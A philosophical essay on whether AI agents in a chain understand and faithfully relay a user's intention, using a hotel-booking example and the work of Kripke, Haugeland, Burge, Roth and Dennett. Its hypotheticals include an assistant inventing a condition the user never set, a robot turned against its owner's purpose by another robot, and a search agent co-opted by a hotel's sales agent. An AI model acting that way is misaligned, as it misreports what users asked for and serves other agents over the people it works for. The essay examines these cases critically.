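The proposal also makes the meaning of a message depend on a person earlier in the chain. Suppose a timer starts the same search every Monday, and the assistant sends the same message. One can answer that a person set the timer, as is true in most real systems, but someone who set it months ago had even less in mind about these streets than the user did.

She does read the final answer, but usually not the messages between the agents. If what matters is how readers *would* understand a text, nobody has to read the messages, because an engineer could open the log and follow them. That standard is too easy to meet, however, because a sentence in the sand has possible readers too.

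The photocopier account works much better for names the user supplied. If she typed "St Anne's" and the assistant copied it into its message, the copy comes from what she wrote as plainly as a photocopy comes from its original.

### Taking up a name

Many places may be called St Anne's, though, and the next agent has to use the name and not merely copy it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known account of how people do this. Someone names a thing, other people pick up the name from that person, and others pick it up from them. A speaker centuries later can then refer to Aristotle through a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

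A speaker can refer to someone by name while knowing very little about them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, he makes a false claim about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. The history of the word in Luke's community determines who "Peano" refers to, not his beliefs or his ability to recognise Peano. By contrast, ants whose tracks happen to spell the same sentence have made no claim about anyone.

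Mandelkern and Linzen use this against the argument that models learn only from strings of symbols, which can't by themselves determine what they stand for. They reply that the strings in the training text have histories, and that Luke needs no more than such a history to refer to Peano. Whether a model's "Peano" refers to Peano then depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They do not claim to settle this, but they think a system that uses language as models do looks much closer to Luke than to the ants.

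Other philosophers disagree about the use of this tradition. Steffen Koch defends a Kripkean argument in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), while Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls the strategy needlessly controversial. The philosopher who appeals to programmers' intentions denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that the history of a term does not in general ground what it refers to. For example, the past use of "water" may explain why English speakers refer to H2O and not to some lookalike liquid, but not how they came to refer to anything at all.

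Kripke did require that each new speaker who takes up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I don't meet this condition, and I have started a new chain. Grindrod explains that Kripke added the condition to deal with names that people reuse for something else.

If Searle is right that programs have no intentions, then a program in a chain of agents cannot meet the requirement that a speaker have a certain intention in order to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick version of this requirement from a thin one. On the thick version, a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her substantial beliefs about the name's bearer. Luke is a counterexample, because he intends to talk about the man who proved the theorem but refers to Peano, who did not prove it. The thin version requires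 only a general intention to be part of a linguistic community, which a speaker need not be able to put into words. Mandelkern and Linzen see no clear argument either way on whether a model could have such a slight intention.

Even if a search agent has the thin intention, the user gains little from it. English speakers use "St Anne's" for many places, so an agent that defers to English speakers at large may pick the most famous one, in another city. Kripke's condition is stricter because it concerns the particular person from whom one got the name, here the assistant and, behind it, the user. An agent that served the condition's purpose would keep the town's name attached to the clinic's, check its brief for clues, and report that it had found two candidates instead of picking one. Whether this behaviour amounts to an intention is a further question.

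The British philosopher Gareth Evans objected that the right intention is not always enough, using the example of Madagascar. The name once belonged to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island, although he meant to use the name as his informants did. If a human chain can transfer a name to a new place while everyone in it tries to preserve its original reference, a chain of agents could do so too, even if the agents had every intention that Kripke requires.

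### The case that model outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the words a language model composes have no literal meaning. They claim that a string of words has a literal meaning only if whoever produced it had the right intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If it is false, her intention must have decided what "bat" meant, since the statement would be true on the more obvious interpretation. "Tall" depends on the speaker in a similar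 way. When Sita calls a boy of 130 centimetres tall, she is right if she means tall for a five-year-old.

They then extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and the conventions that give them one differ from place to place. "Boot" means footwear in Canada and can mean the storage space of a car in Britain, so something about the speaker has to determine which conventions she is following. She does not need a conscious plan, as long as a thought about the flying animal, and not the sports equipment, explains why she said "bat".

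Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny models even this much because of how models work. Software cuts a text into pieces called tokens, which often do not match words, and gives each a number. The model works with lists of numbers, called vectors, and they say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever thing it stands for. The same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and they see nothing in it that marks its data as language. Engineers train the model to predict the next token, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together.

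This second premise is weaker than the first. The claim about vectors is true of the vectors a model starts with. But Grindrod explains that the transformer, the design behind current models, recomputes each word's vector using the words around it, so it can treat the "bank" of a river differently from a bank that lends money. Other researchers tested the vectors of BERT, an early transformer, by training a second program to read information off them. They found that BERT had encoded grammatical categories, the roles that words play in a sentence, and which expressions refer to the same thing, although nobody had labelled any of this in the training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still insist that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, objects that this kind of part-by-part account also fits the brain, since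 people have intentions even though no step in the firing of their neurons does.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word's history can take the place of a speaker's intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Kripke himself required an intention to defer, and that a general intention to belong to a community couldn't settle which kind of bat someone means. In their version of the Peano story, the student can defer because reading about Peano gave her a new concept, which explains how she uses his name. If she named an aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept. They argue that a model acquires no such concepts.

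Cappelen and Dever drop the need for intentions. On their theory, a name in a system's output can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information the system associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model has no information about people or things, only about tokens, and that being the effect of something is not enough to represent it. They also think the theory goes wrong when people share a name. If most of the training text about "Muhammad" concerns a famous boxer, the theory implies that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer.

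The same problem may arise for "St Anne's", but the example also suggests a solution. The customer's name presumably reached the chatbot through a prompt or a bank record, not through the training text. Lederman and Mahowald count the prompt among the sources of a model's words, so on their account the name can refer to the right man. Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to allowing this. Suppose Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. Her "bat" means whatever the first speaker's did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make an exception for a model whose use of "tall" takes its meaning from a user's prompt, but they don't say how far the exception extends. They think people rarely use an ambiguous word as Sita does, but this is probably normal for a subagent that knows its task only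 from somebody else's summary.

They also respond to the photocopier example. They agree that copies are meaningful, but say this is only because copying preserves the meaning of the original. A person who copied out Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* carelessly enough would fail to preserve it. To show that models do not preserve meaning, they imagine English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If people had written the same training texts in English*, a model would have learned the same things and produced the same strings. They conclude that models respond to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

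This seems to prove too much. A photocopier would also print the same marks in a world of English* speakers, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. The people in that world can still understand the training text they wrote, and presumably they could understand the model's output too. The thought experiment changes what the texts mean, and if the output inherits its meaning from them, its meaning will change as well. The remark about careless copying is the stronger part of their reply, because a model that composes new sentences has many more ways than a photocopier to lose what a particular author meant.

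Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why the output of models seems meaningful. People treat it as though a competent speaker had written it, which gives it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call *ersatz* meaning. Readers can often learn something this way. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers with a sentence about bats, the reader learns something by assuming that the sentence is about animals. Applied to a chain of agents, their view strangely implies that the messages between agents would not have even ersatz meaning until a person opened the log, because until then nobody treats them as a speaker's words. The user might still get the hotel she wanted. Her intention has conditions of satisfaction, and a series of meaningless strings could cause a booking that meets them, as a series of electrical switches could. One could still compare the booking with what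 she wanted, but could no longer say that a subagent had misunderstood its brief.

### Meaning without a thinking speaker

Grindrod shares the sceptics' doubt that learning to predict words gives a model the sort of connection to the world that thoughts require. But he thinks theories of thought are the wrong guide to whether models use words meaningfully, because words depend on a language that already exists. Following the philosopher Emma Borg, he argues that even if Grice is right that linguistic conventions arose from speakers' intentions, it does not follow that everyone who later uses a convention must have those intentions each time.

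One theory Grindrod adapts is Evans's. Each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. *Producers* deal with the thing directly and can add to that information. *Consumers* draw on it without that contact, as everyone now does with the names of the ancient Greeks, and they count as full users of the name. Grindrod argues that models have stored this information too. Researchers got promising results even from early models with no special training, on tasks such as identifying the person, place and organisation in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS". He concludes that models are consumers that never become producers. Evans required the speaker to show an intention to take part in the practice, but Grindrod removes this requirement.

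Grindrod's other theory comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains a word's meaning by its history of reproduction. People keep using a word because its use benefits both speaker and hearer, and an occurrence of the word is meaningful if that benefit helps explain why the word has occurred again. The benefit plays no part in explaining an ant's track, but Grindrod argues that it does help explain a model's output, because in learning to predict words a model picks up the factors that led people to use them.

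In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton reaches a similar conclusion without choosing a theory of meaning. He points out that maps and written notes have no intentions either, and argues that model outputs have content because people can draw conclusions from them, challenge them and correct them. Agents in a chain can do some of this. If a listings agent finds that a hotel has closed and reports it, the search agent can revise its list. But neither can object that the user never asked for breakfast, because only the assistant has the conversation with the user.

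Grindrod's account works for "breakfast" and for the names of well-known places. It helps less with "the lantern streets", which has no naming practice or history of use. He also leaves open what decides between the possible meanings of an ambiguous or context-dependent expression. The usual answer is the speaker's intention, and the alternatives often rely on pointing, tone of voice or what is in view, which models have little access to. He mentions the philosopher Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. This would have an awkward result in a chain. Suppose the assistant writes "the clinic" without naming it, the search agent assumes it is the one across town, and every later agent goes along with this. On Michaelson's proposal, the assistant's phrase might then refer to the clinic across town, and the search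 agent would not have misread the message, although the user's father is having his operation somewhere else.

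## Must a machine understand an instruction in order to pass it on?

The Welsh interpreter in the story of the mare could replace every word of the farmer's offer without changing its content, because she understood it. Computers also replace symbols without changing their content, yet few people think a pocket calculator understands anything. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) explains how machines do this. Haugeland was writing about single machines, so applying his explanation to a chain of AI agents extends it.

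### Games with meaningless pieces

A *formal system*, as Haugeland defines it, is like a game in which one moves tokens according to rules. Defining such a game means specifying the tokens, the starting position and the legal moves in any position. One of his examples is peg solitaire, which starts with a peg in every hole of a board except the middle one. The player moves by jumping a peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and removing the neighbour. The aim is to end with a single peg in the centre.

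Nothing outside a peg game affects it, including the weather and the price of the pegs. A peg is definitely in a hole or definitely not, and anyone can check in a finite number of steps whether a move is legal. Haugeland calls systems with these features *digital*. He contrasts them with politics and courtship, which people sometimes call games but in which almost anything might matter.

Since only the rules count, one can replace every token with something quite different and lose nothing, as long as the correspondence is exact. Haugeland describes a game with two baskets and 33 dominoes in which the player moves three dominoes at a time, each to the opposite basket. It is the same game as peg solitaire, though it looks nothing like it. Each domino stands for a hole, its basket shows whether the hole is full, and every legal move in one game has a counterpart in the other.

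A computer is an *automatic* formal system, a physical device that makes the moves by itself. It does not need to understand anything to do so, because the rules depend only on the tokens and their positions.

### How meaning survives the rules

Tokens can also have meanings. Haugeland calls a systematic specification of what a system's tokens mean an "interpretation", and he calls the system's rules truth-preserving under an interpretation if they lead only from truths to truths. With such rules and a true starting point, he writes, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself".

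School algebra shows how this works. Suppose that three nights at a hotel, with £30 for parking, cost £480, and let *p* be the price of a night in pounds:

3*p* + 30 = 480
3*p* + 30 = 450 + 30
3*p* = 450
*p* = 150

A machine can derive each line from the previous one by following rules about symbols. One rule lets it replace 480 with 450 + 30, another lets it cancel a term added to both sides, and a third lets it divide both sides by 3. If the first line is true of the hotel, so is the last. But someone could also read *p* as the weight of a crate, where three crates and a 30-kilogram pallet together weigh 480 kilograms. The same four lines then prove that a crate weighs 150 kilograms, and nothing in the machine determines whether they are about the hotel or the crates.

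But the rules have to suit what the tokens mean. Multiplying both sides by −1 turns a true equation into another true equation, so a careless designer might allow it for price limits too. The limit *p* < 150 would then become −*p* < −150, which is true only of hotels that cost more than £150. The machine would have turned a maximum into a minimum without breaking any of its rules. The corrected rule reverses the inequality sign when multiplying by a negative number, and people can prove that it preserves truth. A formal system can work without understanding because the people who chose its rules understood what the tokens mean.

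A compiler, a program that translates other programs, does the same for instructions. Haugeland points out that programmers almost always write for an imaginary machine that is more convenient than the physical one, and that compilers and similar programs make the hardware imitate it, often through several layers. Suppose a programmer types a line that keeps a hotel on a list if its price is below 150. The compiler might replace the line with instructions to fetch a number from a certain place in memory, compare it with 150, and jump elsewhere if it is not smaller. The word "price" no longer appears, and another program may rewrite the result again. If the compilers are correct, the final program still keeps exactly the hotels that the programmer's line would have kept.

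So a series of machines can completely rewrite an instruction several times and still relay it, though none of them understands it. This example supports the postal picture better than the letter did.

A compiler accepts only text in a language in which every expression has an exact definition. If a programmer types "find a quiet hotel", the compiler reports an error and stops. She first has to decide what counts as quiet, perhaps less than 30 decibels in the room at night. In doing so, she interprets the word herself before the compiler starts.

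### Is a language model a system of this kind?

Haugeland argues that one physical object can be many machines at once, and that none of them is what it "really" is. A computer running a chess program manipulates ones and zeros at one level of description and plays chess at another. This suggests that whether a language model is an automatic formal system depends on the level of description. At the level of arithmetic it is one, because it multiplies and adds long lists of numbers by exact rules. At the level of English, where the user's instruction has its meaning, nobody wrote a rule that allows the assistant to turn "a quiet hotel near the clinic" into "a peaceful hotel in the clinic's district". Engineers adjusted the model's numbers until its output resembled their examples and satisfied their raters, but they did not prove that the messages it writes preserve the content of the messages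 it receives.

Haugeland distinguishes algorithms, which are procedures guaranteed to produce a certain result, from heuristics, which are more or less reliable rules of thumb. The same rule can be either, depending on the result one has in mind. "Never trade your queen for a pawn" is a heuristic for winning at chess, since a queen sacrifice is occasionally brilliant, but following it is guaranteed to prevent that trade. A chess computer can therefore follow all its rules perfectly and lose. Similarly, a search agent can settle on the wrong clinic without making any error in its arithmetic.

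Haugeland's comparison of poker chips with coloured sand shows why exactness matters more in a long chain. Players could bet with chips worth 100, 10 and 1, or with tablespoons of blue, red and white sand worth the same amounts. Chips can be counted exactly, but a 2 per cent error in measuring six blue tablespoons comes to 12 units. That is four times the value of the three white tablespoons in a bet of 613, so the small amounts no longer mean anything. He adds that in complicated systems such errors can feed into one another and grow.

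Software can copy the text that agents exchange any number of times without error, but rewording it is less exact. "Quiet" may become "peaceful", and then "away from main roads". Each phrase is close to the one before, but no test settles whether the content is still the same. Experiments on chains of models are needed to show how much gets lost in practice.

Compilers may seem an unfairly high standard, because human interpreters offer no guarantee either. Haugeland did not think that preserving truth was enough for an intelligent machine. He wrote that most conversation has to *make sense*, which requires, among other things, that speakers draw the obvious conclusions from what they accept, answer the questions they are asked, and give orders only when they have the authority. He knew of no precise theory of making sense and called this lack one of the deepest challenges for cognitive science.

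Language models do very well by this looser standard, even without such a theory. But a message can make sense and still fail to preserve what came before it, like the request that added breakfast. A nonsensical addition would do less harm, because the next agent might notice it.

### Commitment to standards

Formal tokens do not come with meanings. Haugeland imagines finding a machine that prints strings such as "=5=1÷", which is nonsense if the symbols have their usual meanings. But if "=" stands for one, "5" for plus, "1" for equals and "÷" for two, the string means that one plus one equals two, and the same scheme turns the machine's other strings into true equations. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the machine's fifteen symbols, and almost all of them produce nonsense. Haugeland concludes that an interpretation that makes sense of the whole output is a rare discovery and reflects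 a real connection between the symbols and numbers.

One can object that the symbols still mean only what people take them to mean, as smoke signals do. Haugeland calls this kind of objection the "hollow shell" strategy: however well the machine behaves, it lacks some further ingredient, such as consciousness, original intentionality or caring about what it says. In 1981 he was not convinced by it. He argued that people attribute a book's words to its author partly because the book pays no attention to them. A perfect robot, however, would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when it met contrary evidence, which would suggest that the opinions were its own. He had more hope for the "poor substitute" strategy, which holds that such machines will never even *seem* to have the full range of human common sense and values.

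In essays from the 1990s onwards, Haugeland came to argue that people understand what they talk about only if they commit themselves to standards for it and hold themselves answerable to the thing itself. Chess was one of his examples. Suppose a player notices her opponent's rook on a square it couldn't have reached. She may check her memory or ask whether someone knocked the board, but she will not simply carry on. If she were willing to accept any piece on any square, she wouldn't be making mistakes about rooks, because nothing in her game would count as a rook. Similarly, a scientist whose result contradicts an accepted theory has to find the error in the result or, if she can't, eventually question the theory. A chess program may never make an illegal move, but that is because its programmers excluded such moves, not because it is committed to the rules.

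On this view, a link that lacks commitment can still pass on a price limit, but it cannot insist that an order no longer serves its point. Suppose the surgeon moves the father's operation to a hospital across the river after the user has sent her request. If she had asked her brother to find the hotel, and he heard about the move, he would tell her that a room beside the clinic was no longer useful. He would regard booking one as a failure, even though it was exactly what she had asked for. A link without commitment might produce a warning about the move, or it might book the room. In Haugeland's later terms, the link has no standards of its own by which either outcome would be a failure.

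### Memory, testimony and computer proofs

The philosopher Tyler Burge gave an influential account of how a process can pass on content without contributing to it. His subject was knowledge rather than instructions, and he began with memory. Suppose a mathematician proves a minor result in the morning and uses it in the afternoon to prove a theorem. In "Content Preservation" (1993), Burge argued that the theorem does not then depend, even partly, on evidence about her memory. Her memory only keeps the earlier step, and her grounds for it, available. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes his definition, on which a "purely preservative" process "introduces no subject matter" and adds no force to a justification. According to the abstract of *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Burge holds that the force of the justification does not even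 depend on how reliable the process is.

Burge extended this account to what people learn from others. His Acceptance Principle is, roughly, that a person is warranted in relying on someone's word unless there is reason not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out his argument that speech and writing are signs of thought, that thought is a sign of a rational source, and that people can rely on rational sources to present the truth. The hearer's warrant is an *entitlement*, which she can have without being able to explain it.

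In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith disputed Burge's comparison of testimony with memory, arguing that memory reconstructs the past instead of storing it. *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* defends Burge but concedes that he needs to identify a mechanism that preserves content. It proposes "anaphoric" thinking, in which a later thought refers back to an earlier one much as "it" refers back to a noun. Pollock challenges an assumption she finds in most work on testimony, that a hearer normally comes to know the very content the speaker expressed. Burge later gave up the claim that knowledge gained from others can be wholly independent of experience, since the hearer has to perceive the words.

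Anaphoric thinking is a useful idea for chains of agents, though its author did not apply it to them. An assistant that writes "follow the user's request, attached below" refers back to the original request, so a later agent can recover details that a summary would have left out.

Burge turned to machines in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). The main example is the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which would have taken a person far too long. Some philosophers concluded that mathematicians were relying on a kind of experiment. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, side with Burge, who argued that the program only automated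 reasoning that Appel and Haken could have done themselves, and that they could rely on it as a mathematician relies on her memory, without first gathering evidence about how reliable computers are.

Duede and Davey argue that this does not extend to language models. Appel and Haken knew how their program checked each map, and could in principle have said at any moment which map it had reached and what it was doing. Nobody can follow a language model's processing like this, so nobody can regard it as their own reasoning done faster. A good record can justify trusting a model's answers, but only in the way it justifies trusting a thermometer. Duede and Davey allow an exception when a model writes out a proof in a form that a separate program, which people do understand, can check step by step. The result can then count as mathematical knowledge even though the model remains opaque.

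The same remedy would work for part of an instruction. A short, transparent program could compare the price limit and the clinic's name in the assistant's message with those in the user's request, and stop the message if they differed. It could also reject any condition the user had not entered in a form. To check "quiet", the program would need a definition, as the compiler did, and it could not check a purpose she never stated.

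Burge's argument also shows why the breakfast condition is odd. The Acceptance Principle applies to statements, but one might defend a similar principle for orders, since the words are a sign that somebody decided something and presumably had a reason. In this case nobody decided that she wanted breakfast. A hotel clerk who read the message would have good grounds to believe, wrongly, that a guest had asked for it.

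### Acting on another person's intention

Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, argues that in shared activity one person can act directly on another's intention, much as people act on their own. His claim about intentions resembles Burge's about knowledge. Philosophers of action usually assume that people can act directly only on their own intentions. On that view, if a woman asks her brother to book a hotel, her intention gives him information about what she wants, and he then forms his own intention to help her. Roth thinks this description doesn't fit much of what people do together.

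People who decide on Monday to travel on Friday don't normally decide again when Friday comes, because they have already settled the question. If Roth's idea extends to her request, the brother can treat her decision to stay near the clinic in the same way. He doesn't have to work out whether she should be there, only how to arrange it. Roth traces this to an entitlement on one side and an authority on the other. Burge, the first person Roth thanks in the paper, uses "entitlement" for a person's right to rely on memory or on someone else's word.

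Roth finds such intentions in the commitments of people who act together. Suppose two friends intend to drive to Las Vegas, and only one of them can drive. If he says they are going by car but refuses to drive, he contradicts himself in a practical way, which suggests that the joint plan commits him personally. People acting together also have commitments to each other. If Jack and Sue are walking together and he goes too fast for her to keep up, she can object as his partner in the walk, in a way that a passer-by cannot.

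Roth does not consider machines that pass messages between people, but the example of a diary suggests that they need not break this connection. If the woman writes "book room near St Anne's" on Monday and acts on the note on Friday, she acts on her own intention. If she sends the same note to her brother through a mail server, he can act on her intention too. Now suppose her AI assistant writes to him instead and asks for a quiet room near St Anne's with breakfast. She had decided on a quiet room near the clinic, but the assistant made up the breakfast condition. Her brother is still carrying out her decision when he looks for somewhere quiet and near the clinic, but not when he rejects a good hotel because it serves no breakfast. The connection therefore holds for some parts of the message and breaks for others.

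Things are different if a machine also receives the message. Roth's participants have intentions of their own and can object to one another. If Searle is right, a search agent has no intentions, so it does not share a plan with the user and cannot act on her decision as the brother does. Her intention may still control what the agent does, as a driver's intention controls a car, but she lacks Sue's grounds for complaint. She can complain to the assistant that it ignored her price limit, and it may apologise, but if it has no commitments, it has not broken one to her. She can't complain to the search agent, because she doesn't know what it was told.

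### A link that asks, checks and refuses

Existing agents already do many of the things a committed person would do, such as asking what an ambiguous request means, checking their results and sometimes refusing a task. Haugeland's 1981 example of a perfect robot gives a reason to take this behavior seriously. If a machine defends its claims and corrects them in light of evidence, what is missing?

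The later Haugeland could reply that checking a result is different from being answerable for it. A search agent may confirm, as instructed, that a hotel is within ten minutes' walk of St Anne's, but a chess program makes the same kind of check when it rejects an illegal move. Commitment also involves being ready to question the instructions, for instance by finding out that the operation is no longer at St Anne's. But an agent with web access might come across the hospital's announcement and report it, so this reply cannot rest on the claim that machines never do this.

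A better reply is that an agent's objections may depend on its instructions in a way that the brother's do not. The brother would object to the pointless booking even if nobody had asked him to look out for problems, and he would probably object again if a hotel clerk told him to stop fussing. If an agent raises such problems only while its standing instructions tell it to, and stops when someone deletes that line or another agent tells it to carry on, the commitment seems to belong to the person who wrote the line. Many subagents also stop running once they have reported, so they cannot stand by the report the next day.

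Like Haugeland's "poor substitute" strategy, this reply depends on how agents behave, so it gets weaker as they behave better. If an agent kept objecting over days of work, despite changes of wording and pressure from other agents, a follower of Haugeland would have to either accept that it was committed or insist that some inner ingredient was still missing. The second answer is the "hollow shell" strategy, which Haugeland found hard to defend.

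Most requests can succeed without commitment anywhere in the chain. If the clinic stays where it is and the assistant copies the conditions correctly, the user gets her hotel. Commitment makes a difference when something happens that nobody planned for. She can trust a compiler because people worked out rules that hold in every case it accepts, and she can trust her brother because he cares whether she gets to their father. With a language model, she has to rely on its record on earlier requests, which may not include one where the hospital moved the patient.

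## Does the question change if human intentionality is derived too?

Most of the views so far explain how the user's brother can act on her decision partly by saying that his thoughts are about hotels and hospitals in their own right. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued instead that human thoughts get their aboutness from elsewhere, just as a machine's states do. If he is right, an AI agent's intentionality may be simpler than the brother's, but it is not of a lower kind, so nobody could rule the agent out as a carrier of intentions merely because its intentionality is derived.

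### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett starts with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When a coin has the right weight, size and material, the machine goes into a state he calls Q, which one could say means "a US quarter has arrived". Some metal slugs also have these features, and the machine makes a mistake if somebody inserts one, though nothing in its mechanism distinguishes the slug from the coin. For Dennett, Q is about quarters, rather than both quarters and slugs, only because the people who designed, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

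Now someone ships the machine to Panama. Dennett reports that between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboa from the same stock as the US quarter, and vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. The machine still accepts the same pieces of metal, but in the story the US quarter now counts as a slug. The state that used to mean "US quarter" therefore means "quarter-balboa", although nothing inside the machine has changed.

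Dennett says that when the meaning changes depends on how the machine came to be in Panama. If the owner of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could recognise quarter-balboas, its first acceptance there is a correct detection. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones acquire a meaning once somebody sees a use for the machine. He thinks there is nothing further to discover about what Q "really" means.

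The same thing can happen to software. Suppose a British firm builds a listings agent that marks a room "within budget" if the price is no higher than 150, and a Dublin firm adopts it unchanged for hotels that charge in euros. The mark now concerns euros instead of pounds. If a Belfast room at £140 is entered in the Dublin list as "140", the mark is wrong, because £140 is more than €150 at recent exchange rates, though the same mark would be right for the British firm.

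Dennett expects his opponents, among them Searle, Burge and the American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, to accept all this about a vending machine, but they disagree with him about people. He imagines a man who sees a horse through the window and is then taken to a planet of "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When the man sees one, does he wrongly think it is a horse, or rightly think it is a schmorse? His opponents believe the question has an answer, however hard it is to find. Dennett thinks the man is in the same position as the machine.

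### The robot and the sleeper

To make this plausible, Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can live that long only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for about four hundred years, and the sleeper can't rely on descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if somebody decided to build a road through it. So the sleeper builds a giant robot that carries the capsule around, finds energy and avoids danger.

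Nobody can steer the robot once the sleeper is unconscious, so it has to make its own plans as conditions change. It may have to compete for energy and water with similar robots built by other people, and work out when to cooperate with them. Dennett supposes that it would need to monitor its own states and report on them. It would set itself secondary goals, some of which might take a century or be ill-advised. He allows that it might even act against the sleeper's purposes, perhaps because another robot had convinced it to put some other mission before its own.

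Dennett told this story to make a point about minds, but it also describes a person's intention that only a machine can act on. The sleeper intends to be alive in 2401. To relay that intention, the robot has to adopt goals that the sleeper never gave it, because a robot that added nothing to its instructions would stand still until its fuel ran out. The sleeper never intended the robot to spend eighty years guarding a reservoir, for example, but the reservoir may keep the capsule running.

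A machine that adds a goal has not necessarily failed to relay an intention, as long as the added goal still depends on the original one. If the robot guards the reservoir for the sake of the capsule, one would expect it to leave when the water dries up. If it stays and lets the capsule fail, guarding the reservoir no longer depends on the original goal. A search agent that prefers side streets because the user wants quiet is like the robot that leaves, provided it would also accept a silent hotel on a main road. The breakfast condition is different because it never served anything she wanted.

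The robot that changes sides has failed at the job the sleeper gave it. But the vending machine in Panama also stopped doing the job its designers gave it, and Dennett did not call that a failure, because a new owner was using it for another job. The first robot may likewise be working very well by the standard of the second robot's mission.

Dennett also doesn't think that a designer's intention settles what a thing is for. Someone may set out to make a pocket watch and produce something useless as a watch but excellent as a paperweight. He thinks we can judge a thing's function more reliably by looking at what it does well than by asking its maker. Suppose a hotel's own sales agent exchanges messages with the search agent, which from then on steers users towards that hotel. By this test, "a sales channel for the hotel" may describe the chain better than "the user's assistant" does.

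The user need not accept that description as the measure of success. Whatever the chain is now for, her own conditions of satisfaction determine whether it carried out her intention. If she ends up in the wrong hotel, the chain has failed to meet those conditions, even if it has become an excellent sales channel.

### From the robot to ourselves

Dennett's opponents would say that the robot has only the intentionality it gets from its job of protecting the sleeper, and that it does not really decide or see anything but only behaves as if it did. Dennett asks them to apply the same reasoning to themselves. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described people and other living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes, like the sleeper, cannot act quickly or knowledgeably in their own interest. People, like the robot, can take up aims of their own and neglect the interests that explain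 why they exist. If the robot's intentionality is derived, Dennett concludes, so is ours.

One objection is that genes have no aims to pass on. Talk of "selfish" genes is as clear a case of as-if intentionality as talk of water that wants to run downhill. Dennett agrees that genes are stupid and only benefit from the design. The designer is natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing, yet works as though it responded to reasons. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm. If anything has original intentionality, he writes, natural selection does, and a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

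Dennett's view also limits what a person can know about her own mind. If the meaning of her thoughts depends on history and use, as state Q's does, she has no special authority about what they mean, and there may sometimes be no fact about it. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in its marshes, which is always methane. Visitors show the tribe acetylene, a related gas, and its members call that "glug" too. Dennett holds that if nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions favours "methane" over a broader meaning, there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake.

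The boy who recited the farmer's offer and the sister who bargained for the mare are products of natural selection like everyone else, and people like them relay intentions every day. If their intentionality is derived, then something with only derived intentionality can relay an intention. This adds little to the boy's case, since even a letter can preserve words without understanding them. It matters for the sister, whose job requires judgement, because it removes one reason for saying that no machine could do her job. It doesn't show that any machine does it well.

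### What remains is prediction

Dennett replaces the question of whether a system *really* has beliefs with the *intentional stance*. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act accordingly. We could predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win. Interpretationism, the view Lederman and Mahowald relied on, turns this method into an account of what beliefs and intentions are.

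This method is not restricted to single agents. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Dennett accused Searle of confusing a system with its parts. A person's stomach digests a pizza, but it would be pointless to search inside him for the part that *enjoys* it. If that is right, a chain of agents might have a purpose that no agent in it has. The aim of keeping the user close to her father could predict what the chain in the hotel search does, even if none of its agents has that aim.

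Different interpretations of the chain's purpose predict different behavior. If its purpose is to meet the conditions the user typed, it should list a hotel that meets them but serves no breakfast. If the chain has added a breakfast requirement, it should leave that hotel out. If its purpose is to keep her near her father, it should search again when the surgeon moves the operation across the river. While the father stays at the clinic, "near the clinic" and "near her father" predict the same results, but an engineer could still distinguish them by sending the chain a false notice of a move. If no such test distinguished them, Dennett would say there was no fact about which purpose the chain had been pursuing.

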